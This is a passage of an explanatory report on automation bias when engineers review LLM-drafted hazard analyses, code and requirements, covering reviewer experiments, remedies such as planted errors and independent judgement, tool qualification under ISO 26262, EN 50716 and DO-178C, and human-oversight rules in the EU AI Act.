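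## Experiments on over-reliance and ways to reduce it

Experiments can measure how many wrong drafts engineers accept, which adoption rates can't, because the researchers know in advance which drafts are wrong. Most recent experiments of this kind test software developers on short pieces of code. No published experiment appears to have measured how often safety engineers catch errors in a hazard analysis drafted by an LLM. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) develops a theory about AI assistance in safety engineering but doesn't test people. The closest evidence arose by accident, when the people judging generated loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes accepted all 22 that were linked to hazards of other systems, such as a satellite.

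### Automation bias before LLMs

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before LLMs existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by accepting QM for a hazard that should be rated ASIL B. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a hazard missing from a generated list, because the machine didn't flag it.

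According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research attributed automation bias to limited attention and found that people are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. If so, telling reviewers to be careful will achieve little unless they also have time to check.

Research on the security of generated code has produced similar findings. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of generated samples failed security tests, and another reporting that developers rate generated code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

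### Judging generated assertions

The clearest recent measurement is in Kaufman and Murali's *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is false. Some researchers want people to review these short statements instead of whole programs, much as CLEARSY's engineers review rules instead of railway data.

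The experiment had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, along with an assertion for each function that an older model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) had written. They judged whether each assertion was correct and said how confident they were. About half the assertions were wrong.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Random guessing would have caught about as many wrong assertions but recognised fewer of the correct ones.

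At these rates, review would reduce the share of wrong assertions only slightly. If a model wrote 100 assertions and 10 were wrong, reviewers would accept about 67 correct assertions and 5 wrong ones, so about 7% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong. They would also reject more than 20 correct ones.

Results for individual functions are more worrying than the average. One function returns the values that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1, but the faulty assertion requires 1 to appear twice. Of the programmers who saw this assertion, 90% accepted it, nearly the same as the 92% acceptance rate among those who saw the correct version.

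The opposite happened with a function that matches brackets. About 82% rejected the faulty assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one. These are extreme cases among the 26 functions, but they show that a high detection rate is weak evidence of good reviewing unless the same reviewers also accept correct work.

Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience, Python skill or LLM use predicted accuracy. They also asked ten other people to think aloud while doing the task. These participants often looked for an example that would break an assertion, but usually only after they suspected it, so they usually didn't apply this test, the one most likely to expose an error, to assertions that seemed plausible.

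The experiment didn't include assertions written by people, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from trusting AI. It may be harder to refute a statement than to confirm one. An engineer responsible for a brake system might also try harder than the participants, who weren't responsible for a product, but would have to check far more than a few lines of code.

### Extra information that raises trust

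Companies often give reviewers more information to help them, such as an explanation of the draft. Kaufman and Murali had expected explanations to help, but even accurate ones didn't improve the programmers' judgement. When explanations left out part of what the assertion checked, the programmers' accuracy was 54%, significantly worse than with accurate explanations, yet their confidence was higher than with no explanation (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

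Trust can also rise while reliance falls. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people review nine proposed changes to Python programs. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw some recommendations alone, some with reasons, and some with reasons and detailed explanations linked to highlighted lines of code. Average trust rose with each addition, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 out of 5. Agreement with the AI, however, peaked at 89% when people saw reasons without the detailed explanations.

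Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations may have led people to question the AI more. That would be welcome if people disagreed when the AI was wrong, but the agreement rate doesn't measure that. A fault in the shuffling also spread the tasks unevenly across the three versions, which may explain part of the difference.

A simpler idea is to label generated code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as LLM-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled code when it was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count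 how many the reviewers found, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

Adding an AI reviewer has also had mixed results. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), LLM-generated reviews redirected expert developers' attention in a controlled study. The developers found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

### How many errors remain after review

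In the SAFARI benchmark, models given worked examples marked 14.9% of the hazards that needed an ASIL as QM. Out of 1,000 such hazards, that would be 149 wrong ratings. The number left after one review is:

errors left = 149 × (1 − catch rate)

Nobody has measured the catch rate for this task, so the two rates used here, 80% and 50%, are assumptions. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the 80% figure to Fagan, who reported in 1976 that formal inspections could in some cases find up to 80% of errors before testing. That rate is optimistic for one engineer reading a table, because those inspections involved small teams with assigned roles, a checklist and a meeting. The 50% rate is close to what the 86 programmers achieved with wrong assertions.

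At 80%, about 30 of the 149 hazards would still have no safety goal after the review. At 50%, about 75 would.

The quality of the draft matters as much as the skill of the reviewer. When the SAFARI models wrote out their reasoning first, they marked 41.0% of these hazards as QM. A reviewer who caught 80% of these errors would miss 82 per 1,000 hazards, more than the weaker reviewer misses with the better prompt.

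A natural response is to add a second reviewer. If each catches 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss an error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which leaves about 6 of the 149. But mistakes are rarely unrelated, because some errors are hard for everyone. Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. Two similar reviewers who work separately both miss it with a chance of *m*². Averaged over all the errors:

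average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much errors differ in how hard they are to spot. If every error is equally hard, the variance is zero and the second reviewer gives the full benefit. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 90% of one half of the errors and 10% of the other half. Each reviewer still catches 50% overall, but the variance is 0.16, so two reviewers together miss 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41% of the errors.

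| Assumed catch rate for each reviewer | Errors left by one reviewer | Errors left by two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every error | 30 | 6 |
| 50% for every error | 75 | 37 |
| 90% for half the errors, 10% for the rest | 75 | 61 |

In the last row, a third reviewer would reduce the number of remaining errors only to 54, nearly all of them hard ones. A company that assumed independence would expect 19 to remain.

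The assertion experiment suggests that differences in difficulty can be this large. At a detection rate of 10%, there is about a one in three chance that ten separate reviewers would all miss the fault in the list function. A second reviewer helps most if they know different things from the first. For example, someone who studies driver behaviour may notice a bad controllability rating that two software engineers would accept. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, because they may just agree with it.

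### Judging before seeing the suggestion

One way to prevent automation bias is to have the engineer decide before seeing the model's answer. The engineer would rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability from the description alone, then compare the ratings with the model's. An engineer who has already chosen C2 for controllability has a reason to question the model's C1, whereas one who sees the C1 first may look only for reasons to agree.

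*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research on AI-assisted decisions in which people relied less on the AI when they formed their own view before turning to its output. People seldom did this unprompted in a preliminary study for *ValiAssist*, in which Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with teaching experience check LLM-written feedback on students' programs. The participants read the student's code and formed a view before turning to the feedback in only 12% of 178 cases. In 30%, they dealt with the feedback without touching the code, although it was on screen and they may have glanced at it.

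An engineer who rates every hazard before seeing the model's rating does much of the work that the model was supposed to save. A company could limit this step to controllability, where the SAFARI models did worst, or to a random sample of hazards. The sample would also let the company measure how often the engineers and the model disagree when neither has influenced the other.

The method doesn't suit every artefact, since nobody will write a whole program just to review a generated one. But a reviewer could write down a few difficult inputs and their correct results before reading the code. In the assertion experiment, a programmer who had started with a list containing a repeated value would have had a good chance of spotting the fault.

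### Planted errors

The Volvo Cars group's proposal to mix failed code into reviews could also work for hazard analysis. A company might change 20 ratings in a hazard table from ASIL B to QM and count how many of the changes reviewers find.

Researchers already use a simple version on their own participants. Kaufman and Murali included three attention checks and excluded anyone who failed one.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94% (at 95% confidence). At those rates, between about 9 and 65 of the 149 wrong ratings would remain undetected. Combining results from several reviewers or months would narrow the range.

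The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. A reviewer who catches absurd ratings may still miss wrong ratings that look plausible, so the best errors to plant are ones the same model has made before. The test should also include correct entries that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Someone could forget to remove an error planted in a safety document, so the company needs a list of the planted errors and an automatic check that blocks release until all are gone. It should also avoid punishing reviewers for low scores, because that would encourage them to hunt for planted errors and neglect everything else.

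### Smaller changes

Reviewers get tired, so they are likely to review a shorter draft more attentively. Kaufman and Murali gave each participant ten assertions because people in a pilot began to lose attention after that. Each assertion took about two and a quarter minutes. At that pace, reviewing a table of 1,000 hazards would take about 37 hours, or 100 sessions of ten, which is far more than a single afternoon.

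*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests, among other ideas, that software teams divide a generated change into parts that reviewers can understand separately. The paper reports a participatory design study, in which future users help to design a tool. In the first workshop, 17 practitioners described the problems they had when reviewing LLM-generated changes to several files. Of the 17 votes they cast for problems they considered dangerous, 12 went to problems of trust. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch solutions.

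The resulting design has three levels. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then looks at the risks in each file, and then reads the code in chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of changes that still compiles and passes the tests when applied on its own. Each chunk links to the part of the prompt it addresses.

Heander and colleagues then showed 43 practitioners an animated demonstration. The practitioners rated the chunk view highest of the three levels, at 3.91 out of 5. 72% said they would use such a tool, and 63% expected it to reduce the effort of reviewing. The study didn't measure how many faults people found using the tool. Less effort could mean that reviewers waste less time on harmless code, or that they read less of everything.

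Dividing the work also makes some errors harder to see. One chunk might change how often the software reads a wheel-speed sensor, while another changes how long it waits before treating a reading as old. Each change could be reasonable by itself, but together they might make the brakes use outdated readings, so someone still has to review the combined change. Hazards that the model omitted will not appear in any chunk.

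### Links to sources

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes as much work as checking the draft itself. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance in general, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A link to the exact clause behind a requirement can make checking easy in this way. If a draft sets a limit of 100 milliseconds, the engineer can open the source and see whether the number is there.

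A model's account of its own reasoning may repeat the mistake in the draft. The tool designed with Heander and colleagues links each chunk to the prompt and the model's reasoning, but only the prompt is independent of the model. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

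Links take time to follow, and they can be wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats missing or incorrect links between hazards, losses and constraints as a hazard of the analysis tool itself, because they stop reviewers from noticing gaps. A program can check that a link leads to a real clause, but an engineer has to check that the clause supports the claim. A page full of references may look so thorough that nobody opens them. Planting a few wrong links would show whether reviewers open them.

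### Warnings, confidence and risk signals

The simplest remedy is a permanent warning that AI can make mistakes, but there is little evidence that it works. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tested a chatbot that estimates both how trustworthy its answers are and how much the user trusts them. If the user's trust appears too high, the chatbot displays the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

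Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, while a researcher secretly introduced flaws into some of the answers. The users' measured trust stayed the same after 16 of 25 flaws. A warning shown alone left trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 occasions when users seemed to trust the chatbot too much.

In other cases, the researcher also had the chatbot correct or explain its answer. Trust then changed on 19 of 21 occasions, rising 14 times and falling only 5. When people already trusted the system too much, explanations raised their trust further on three of four occasions. A company that tries to reduce over-reliance by having the model explain its answers could therefore make the problem worse.

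The study wasn't designed to test cause and effect. The researchers chose when to intervene and scored the chatbot's trustworthiness by their own judgement. The system started every session with a score taken from a general knowledge benchmark, so it always classified users as trusting it too little at first and showed them a message saying they could rely on it. Users who had just read that message had less reason to take a later warning seriously. Some message would have been due on about 70% of steps, and people soon stop noticing a message that is nearly always there.

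A signal is more useful if it tells reviewers where to look. The design by Heander and colleagues marks lines of code as risky if developers have rarely changed them. This is easy to calculate but doesn't work for new files, which have no history. Car companies have a better option because traceability links connect code to the ASIL of the hazard behind it. An engineer could spend more time on code that implements an ASIL D requirement, if the rating is right.

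The same design includes an AI "judge" that gives each part of a change a red, yellow or green light. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is also an LLM and say that the tool should present the judge's verdicts as uncertain. A green light is more dangerous than a false red one, because reviewers can take it as permission to stop looking. A participant who tried an early version of ValiAssist said of its coloured icons that "if it's green, I can have less attention to it". Showing only red and yellow lights would be safer, although reviewers may come to read a missing light as approval.

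The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives each hazard a confidence grade, but its developers warn that engineers may rely too much on a single run when another could give different results. Running the analysis several times costs little and would show which findings are unstable, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

### Explicit criteria

Two reviewers can apply different standards to the same draft, and a single reviewer's standards can change within a day. Writing the criteria down lets reviewers apply them consistently and notice when the criteria are wrong.

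Tang and colleagues built ValiAssist to help programming instructors do this. When an instructor corrects a piece of generated feedback, the tool turns the correction into a rule with a condition and an action. For example, if a student's code has severe problems and the feedback doesn't mention office hours, the rule adds an invitation to attend. The tool highlights the text that triggered the rule, and the instructor can edit the rule before and after applying it to other students' feedback.

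Sixteen instructors compared ValiAssist with a version that used rules in ordinary language. The results were:

| | ValiAssist | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's own criteria met by approved feedback | 91% | 57% |
| Accuracy of faulty rules after the instructor repaired them | 77% | 32% |
| Changes to the rules while checking feedback (average per person) | 2.75 | 0.44 |
| Suggested revisions reviewed after each run | about 6 | about 10 |

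Neither the number of messages that instructors approved nor the effort they reported differed significantly between ordinary language and ValiAssist. With ordinary language, one participant wrote five rules, never returned to them and kept accepting revisions that broke most of them. The same participant checked more actively with ValiAssist.

Instructors probably did better because they could see which part of a rule had failed and fix it. The smaller batches may have helped too, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Better automation probably wasn't the cause, since in a separate test of 240 cases, ValiAssist was right about whether a rule applied 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary-language method.

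The 91% measures whether feedback met the instructor's own criteria, so a consistent instructor with bad criteria would also score well. A mistake has larger consequences in hazard analysis. Suppose an engineer corrects one case and creates a rule that a hazard is easy to control whenever the pedestrian is more than 30 metres away. That may be reasonable for a car at 40 km/h but not for one at 100 km/h, and the tool could apply the rule to hundreds of hazards. Someone should therefore review each rule as carefully as a safety requirement and test it on cases where it shouldn't apply.

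### Rotation and time limits

Someone who reviews the same model's work every day may learn its weaknesses, but may also get used to approving it. Rotating reviewers brings in people who haven't formed that habit. It could also reduce shared blind spots if the newcomers have different expertise. None of the experiments described here tested rotation, so the case for it rests mainly on the lower probability that reviewers with different blind spots will all miss the same error.

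Rotating reviewers has a drawback in safety work, because a newcomer doesn't know why the team made earlier decisions. Keeping one reviewer who knows the product and rotating the other partly solves this.

The loss of attention in Kaufman and Murali's pilot gives some support for limiting the length of a session. There is less support for setting a minimum time for each item. People who caught wrong assertions did take longer, but perhaps only because they had spotted something and wanted to confirm it. Making everyone wait would not make them look for a counterexample.

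### Will engineers bypass the extra steps?

Most of these remedies slow people down, and engineers may find ways around them. In a pilot, Gao and colleagues noticed that some participants finished too quickly to have done much reviewing of the code, so they added a compulsory text box for reasons. In the main study, one participant still completed all nine reviews and the questionnaires in 4 minutes and 10 seconds, less than half a minute per review. Heander and colleagues received 97 responses to their survey and discarded 54 because they appeared to be LLM-generated. If a company requires a written justification for each approval, engineers could use a model to write those too.

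Deadlines make over-reliance more likely. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a study plan with no results yet, notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

Whether judging first is worth the extra time depends on how much it improves the review. Suppose it adds two minutes per hazard and raises the catch rate from 50% to 80%. For the 1,000 hazards above, it would take 33 extra hours and catch 45 more wrong ratings, or about 45 minutes for each. That is worthwhile if the alternative is a car with no safety goal for a dangerous fault. If the catch rate rose only to 55%, each additional error would take about four and a half hours to find, and the company might do better to improve the prompt. These figures are invented, but a company could measure its own by planting errors before and after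 it introduces the step.

Extra effort is easiest to justify where a mistake does the most damage, which in hazard analysis is the decision to accept a QM rating. An engineer could rate those cases independently and review the rest normally. The best steps also produce something that others can check. A colleague can compare an independent rating with the model's answer, but a ticked box doesn't show whether the engineer reviewed that answer.

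ValiAssist improved checking, and its users reported no significant increase in effort. But they used it for less than half an hour, in a laboratory, with no customer deadline. If a company's reviewers start to approve planted errors a few months after a new checking step begins, managers should first check whether the schedule leaves enough time for it.

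## What safety standards and the EU AI Act ask of the human check

Safety standards already require companies to show that their development tools won't put unnoticed faults into a product. These rules apply to an LLM that drafts or reviews engineering work, and how strict they are depends largely on the human check that follows. The EU AI Act also has rules on human oversight, which mention automation bias by name, but they cover fewer systems than many engineers might expect.

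### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

A faulty compiler can turn a correct brake program into faulty code that ends up in the car, and no reviewer of the original program could find the mistake. A test tool can't add a fault to the program, but it can leave one undetected by reporting a failed test as a pass.

ISO 26262 therefore makes engineers rate each tool for the way they use it. They answer two questions:

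- Tool impact (TI): could a malfunction of the tool introduce an error into safety-related work, or fail to detect one? If not, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
- Tool error detection (TD): how confident are the engineers that their process would prevent or detect such an error? High confidence gives TD1, medium gives TD2 and anything lower gives TD3.

The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

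| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means the company needs more evidence about the tool. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. To qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, the company can point to a record of successful use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool itself, or use one that the supplier developed to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool on an ASIL D product, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends the last two methods.

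### One model with two kinds of review

Suppose an LLM drafts the ASIL D code that reacts when a car's wheel-speed readings stop. The draft could treat an old reading as a fresh one, so the tool impact is TI2.

At one company, a tester who hasn't seen the code writes tests from the requirement, and a second engineer reviews the code against the requirement and the hazard the requirement addresses. The company argues that these steps would almost certainly expose a bad draft, so it chooses TD1. This makes the LLM a TCL1 tool, which needs no qualification.

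At another company, the developer reads the draft for a few minutes and runs tests that the same model wrote. An honest rating would be TD3, which gives TCL3. The company would then have to qualify the LLM, which would be very hard. A record of successful use loses much of its value when the supplier changes the model, and good results on a thousand prompts don't guarantee a good result on the next. Suppliers of general-purpose LLMs don't develop them to ISO 26262. The company would probably have to improve its checks instead.

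The same model can therefore get the best or the worst level, depending only on what a company believes about its own checks. ISO 26262 sets no minimum detection rate for TD1. Suppose 100 drafts are faulty and independent tests expose 80 of them. A reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining 20 lets four through, and one who catches 50% lets ten through. A company could claim high confidence in either case. If the tests share the model's mistakes and expose none of the faults, a reviewer who catches 50% lets 50 through. These rates are invented, but few companies have measured rates to use instead.

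Engineers' confidence is also a poor substitute for measurement, as the experiment with generated assertions showed. ISO 26262 advises engineers to choose the more cautious rating when in doubt, and a company has good reason for doubt if it has never measured how many faults its reviewers catch.

### Nvidia's requirements reviewer

Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, work through this rating for an LLM tool at the chipmaker Nvidia. The tool checks whether the software requirements for DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for cars, are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down. It can't edit the requirements, and engineers decide what to do about its findings.

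The tool could miss a defect, so its impact is TI2. Di Miscio and Saracino choose TD1 because of safeguards in the tool, checks on its inputs and outputs, rules for using it, and later development steps that could catch what it misses. They therefore expect the tool to be classified as TCL1. They also say that its results may not be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

They list automation bias among the risks and warn that missed defects can make people complacent. They propose tuning the tool to miss as little as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. One extra false alarm does less harm than a hidden defect, but engineers may stop reading the alarms if too many are false.

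A bigger problem with the TD1 rating is that it relies partly on engineers catching what the tool misses. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that people can't do all this reviewing by hand, because thousands of artefacts give tens of millions of pairs to compare. For example, 5,000 artefacts form about 12.5 million pairs, which would take roughly 26,000 eight-hour days at one minute each. Traceability links would rule out most of these pairs, so the actual work would be smaller. Still, if engineers have too little time to review the requirements without the tool, they may also have too little time to catch what it misses.

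Nvidia's plan includes a reference data set for scoring the tool. To support TD1, the company would also need to know how many planted defects get past the tool and the engineers together.

### Tool classes in rail and aviation

The railway software standard EN 50716 sorts tools by the harm they could do:

- T1 tools produce nothing that contributes to the running software or its data, even indirectly.
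- T2 tools help with testing or verification. They can miss a fault but can't create one in the software.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes to the software or its data, directly or indirectly.

CLEARSY's solver, which checks railway data, has a T2 certificate under EN 50128, the standard that EN 50716 replaced. The class for Claude's work at CLEARSY would depend on the task. Drafting rules fits T2, because a mistake in a rule can hide bad data but can't create any. CLEARSY also plans to let engineers ask an LLM to change the data. That fits T3, because a mistake could end up in what a train reads.

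An LLM that drafts hazard analyses or requirements is harder to classify. The usual examples of T1 tools include requirements tools that can't generate code, but those only store what engineers write. An LLM's omissions can carry through into the code, so T3 would be the safer classification.

For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence that the output is correct or that its process will detect faults in it. It can use the same checks it would apply to manual work. Lecomte and Germain therefore offer CLEARSY's table of review targets as the core of an argument for qualifying its pipeline under EN 50716. They also note that EN 50716 highly recommends formal methods at every safety integrity level, the railway equivalent of the ASIL. The older EN 50128 gave them the weaker rating of "recommended" at the two lowest levels. Wider use of formal methods would make railway companies less dependent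 on people reading code, though someone would still have to review the rules.

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 specifies what the qualification involves. A tool needs it only if the company uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step without verifying the output in the usual way. The tool qualification level (TQL) then depends on the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor:

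| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and the company also drops other work because of it | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An LLM that drafts level A code needs no qualification if engineers verify the code as fully as they would verify a colleague's. If they skip some of that verification because they trust the model, the LLM needs TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level, which requires the tool itself to be developed with roughly the rigour of level A software. It is hard to see how anyone could meet that requirement for a model whose behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text.

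Aviation has the clearest rule of the three, because whether a tool needs qualification depends on what work the company stops doing. But the rule applies only to formal changes in the process. If reviewers read less carefully but still sign every form, the change won't appear in the paperwork.

### Guidance on generative AI

DO-330 (2011) and the second edition of ISO 26262 (2018) predate ChatGPT. Much of the newer guidance on AI and safety concerns AI that runs inside a product. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, deals mainly with AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, has a separate category for AI that engineers use only during development, but it contains guidance, not requirements, and covers AI in general rather than the particular problems of LLMs. MISRA addresses LLM-generated code directly, but only for C and C++.

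Companies therefore have to apply general tool rules to LLMs largely by analogy. This may be reasonable, since rules written for one generation of models could soon be outdated, but it leaves each company to decide what counts as a good enough review.

### Who is responsible for approval

Under all these standards, people and companies remain responsible for the product. ISO 26262 requires the release documents to name the person responsible for the release. For ASIL D, the functional safety assessor's management, resources and release authority must be independent of the department that developed the product. EN 50716 sets out roles such as designer, tester, verifier and validator, none of which an LLM can hold, and limits which of them one person can combine.

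Signing off on generated hazards makes an engineer answerable for them, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer had time to read them. An engineer who approves 1,000 is as responsible for each one as a colleague who wrote and approved 50.

Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, proposes rules that would make such approvals more meaningful. Companies would mark AI-generated content as a proposal until a person had reviewed and accepted it. Each claim would also have a status, such as "early target" or "verified figure", so the approver would know which numbers still needed evidence. A hurried engineer could still accept everything at once, but later reviewers would see who had accepted what.

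### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
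- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The duty to enable this awareness falls on the provider, which supplies the system, rather than the deployer, which uses it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn users about over-reliance, for instance, but can't give them more time to check.

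Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little, since a warning shown alone usually left users' trust unchanged in the chatbot experiment described earlier. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways authorities might test compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the manual mentions automation bias, but it would take an experiment to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers reject.

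When AI identifies a person remotely, for instance by their face, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. It does not require a second reviewer for safety-related engineering work.

### Does Article 14 cover an LLM used in development?

An LLM that an engineer uses to draft code for a car probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. For regulated products, an AI system is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component as part of a product or AI system that either has a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. An LLM on an engineer's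 computer isn't part of the car, even if the code it drafts is.

According to the introduction to the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A general coding assistant has no such purpose.

Another new provision treats AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. A model that drafts faulty brake code probably still falls outside the definition, because it requires a component and engineers can check the code before it goes into a car. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of systems that are or aren't high-risk. The Commission said the examples weren't exhaustive, so companies may still need legal advice about an unusual tool.

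Even AI that runs inside a car or train isn't directly subject to Article 14. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* page, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by the EU laws on motor vehicles, railways and marine equipment. For these sectors, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes more detailed product rules. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group. Medical devices remain outside it, so Article 14 could apply directly to AI that controls an infusion pump, but it wouldn't normally apply to an LLM that helps engineers maintain the pump's risk file.

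CLEARSY's planned log of LLM proposals and solver verdicts is a good idea, but Article 14 probably doesn't require it for a tool that prepares railway data.

Article 4 of the Act does apply to development tools, because it covers companies that use AI systems of any risk level. It requires them to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account what people already know and how they will use the system. Teaching engineers about over-reliance would fit this duty well. The amended article doesn't require a company to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, and it doesn't set a standard for reviewing generated work.

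### When the high-risk rules apply

The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as certain systems for hiring and education. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

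One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Companies therefore have few official details about what good oversight looks like, even for systems that Article 14 covers.

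### Sorting LLM uses by risk

The rules for tools in safety standards and the EU AI Act both leave companies to decide how much checking each use of an LLM needs. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting uses by how autonomously the LLM works and how much harm a wrong output could do.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) adds a third factor, the observability of the artefact, which is roughly how easily people can see what the LLM has produced and whether it is wrong. The paper applies the resulting IAO taxonomy (impact, autonomy and observability) across the engineering process and compares the safeguards for LLMs with those for older kinds of automation.

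The third factor matters because two uses can match on the other two and still need very different checks. Suppose an LLM drafts a vehicle program and a hazard list, and an engineer must approve both. The autonomy is the same, and a mistake in either could injure someone. A program that reads a nonexistent signal fails as soon as it runs, but a hazard list that omits a malfunction can still look complete to the engineer. A scheme with only the other two factors might give both drafts the same review.

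Observability is related to tool error detection in ISO 26262, but to assess it, engineers consider the artefact before they credit their process with finding errors. Observability also depends on the reviewer's expertise, so a company should rate it for the people who will do the review.

Thomas and Wagner also examine how culture and psychology affect trust in these tools. They treat both unwarranted rejection and over-reliance as risks. An engineer who refuses to use a model may miss a hazard that it would have suggested. A review process that makes every use of an LLM very slow could also lose useful warnings, so the right amount of review isn't simply the maximum.

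### Are existing review duties enough?

Ji argues that LLMs fit within existing safety practice when engineers use them for drafting and for answering questions. Safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output in an approved process. The argument is strong because a sound check should catch a bad requirement whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The aviation rule follows the same principle.

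The argument depends on the human check being as good as before. Existing processes were developed for human authors, who could write only so much in a day and could explain their decisions. An LLM can write much more, so a review that took an afternoon can take weeks. Existing processes also rely on tools behaving predictably, which LLMs often don't.

Ji's example shows why the author's explanation matters. An illustration in the specification of SysML v2, a language for modelling systems, requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. Claude correctly pointed out that this would require decelerating at about 3.9 g, more than tyres can provide. But no one, including Claude, could learn from the SysML model why its author had chosen 10 metres. If an LLM had supplied the number, there might be no author to ask. Ji defends the existing duties but accepts that current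 modelling methods make no provision for AI as a participant and need revision.

Zafar (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, recommends better validation practices and training for engineers, but says researchers still need to test whether these measures work. Most proposals for stricter rules also still need testing. Requiring more signatures, for example, could just add approvals that nobody has time to do properly.

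The existing duties seem sound as written, because they already require companies to justify their confidence in the check, but a company can do this without measuring anything. Assessors could ask for the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and for a new measurement whenever the model or the workload changes. If a company chose TD1 when each engineer reviewed 20 drafts a day, it should need new evidence to keep that rating when the number rises to 200.
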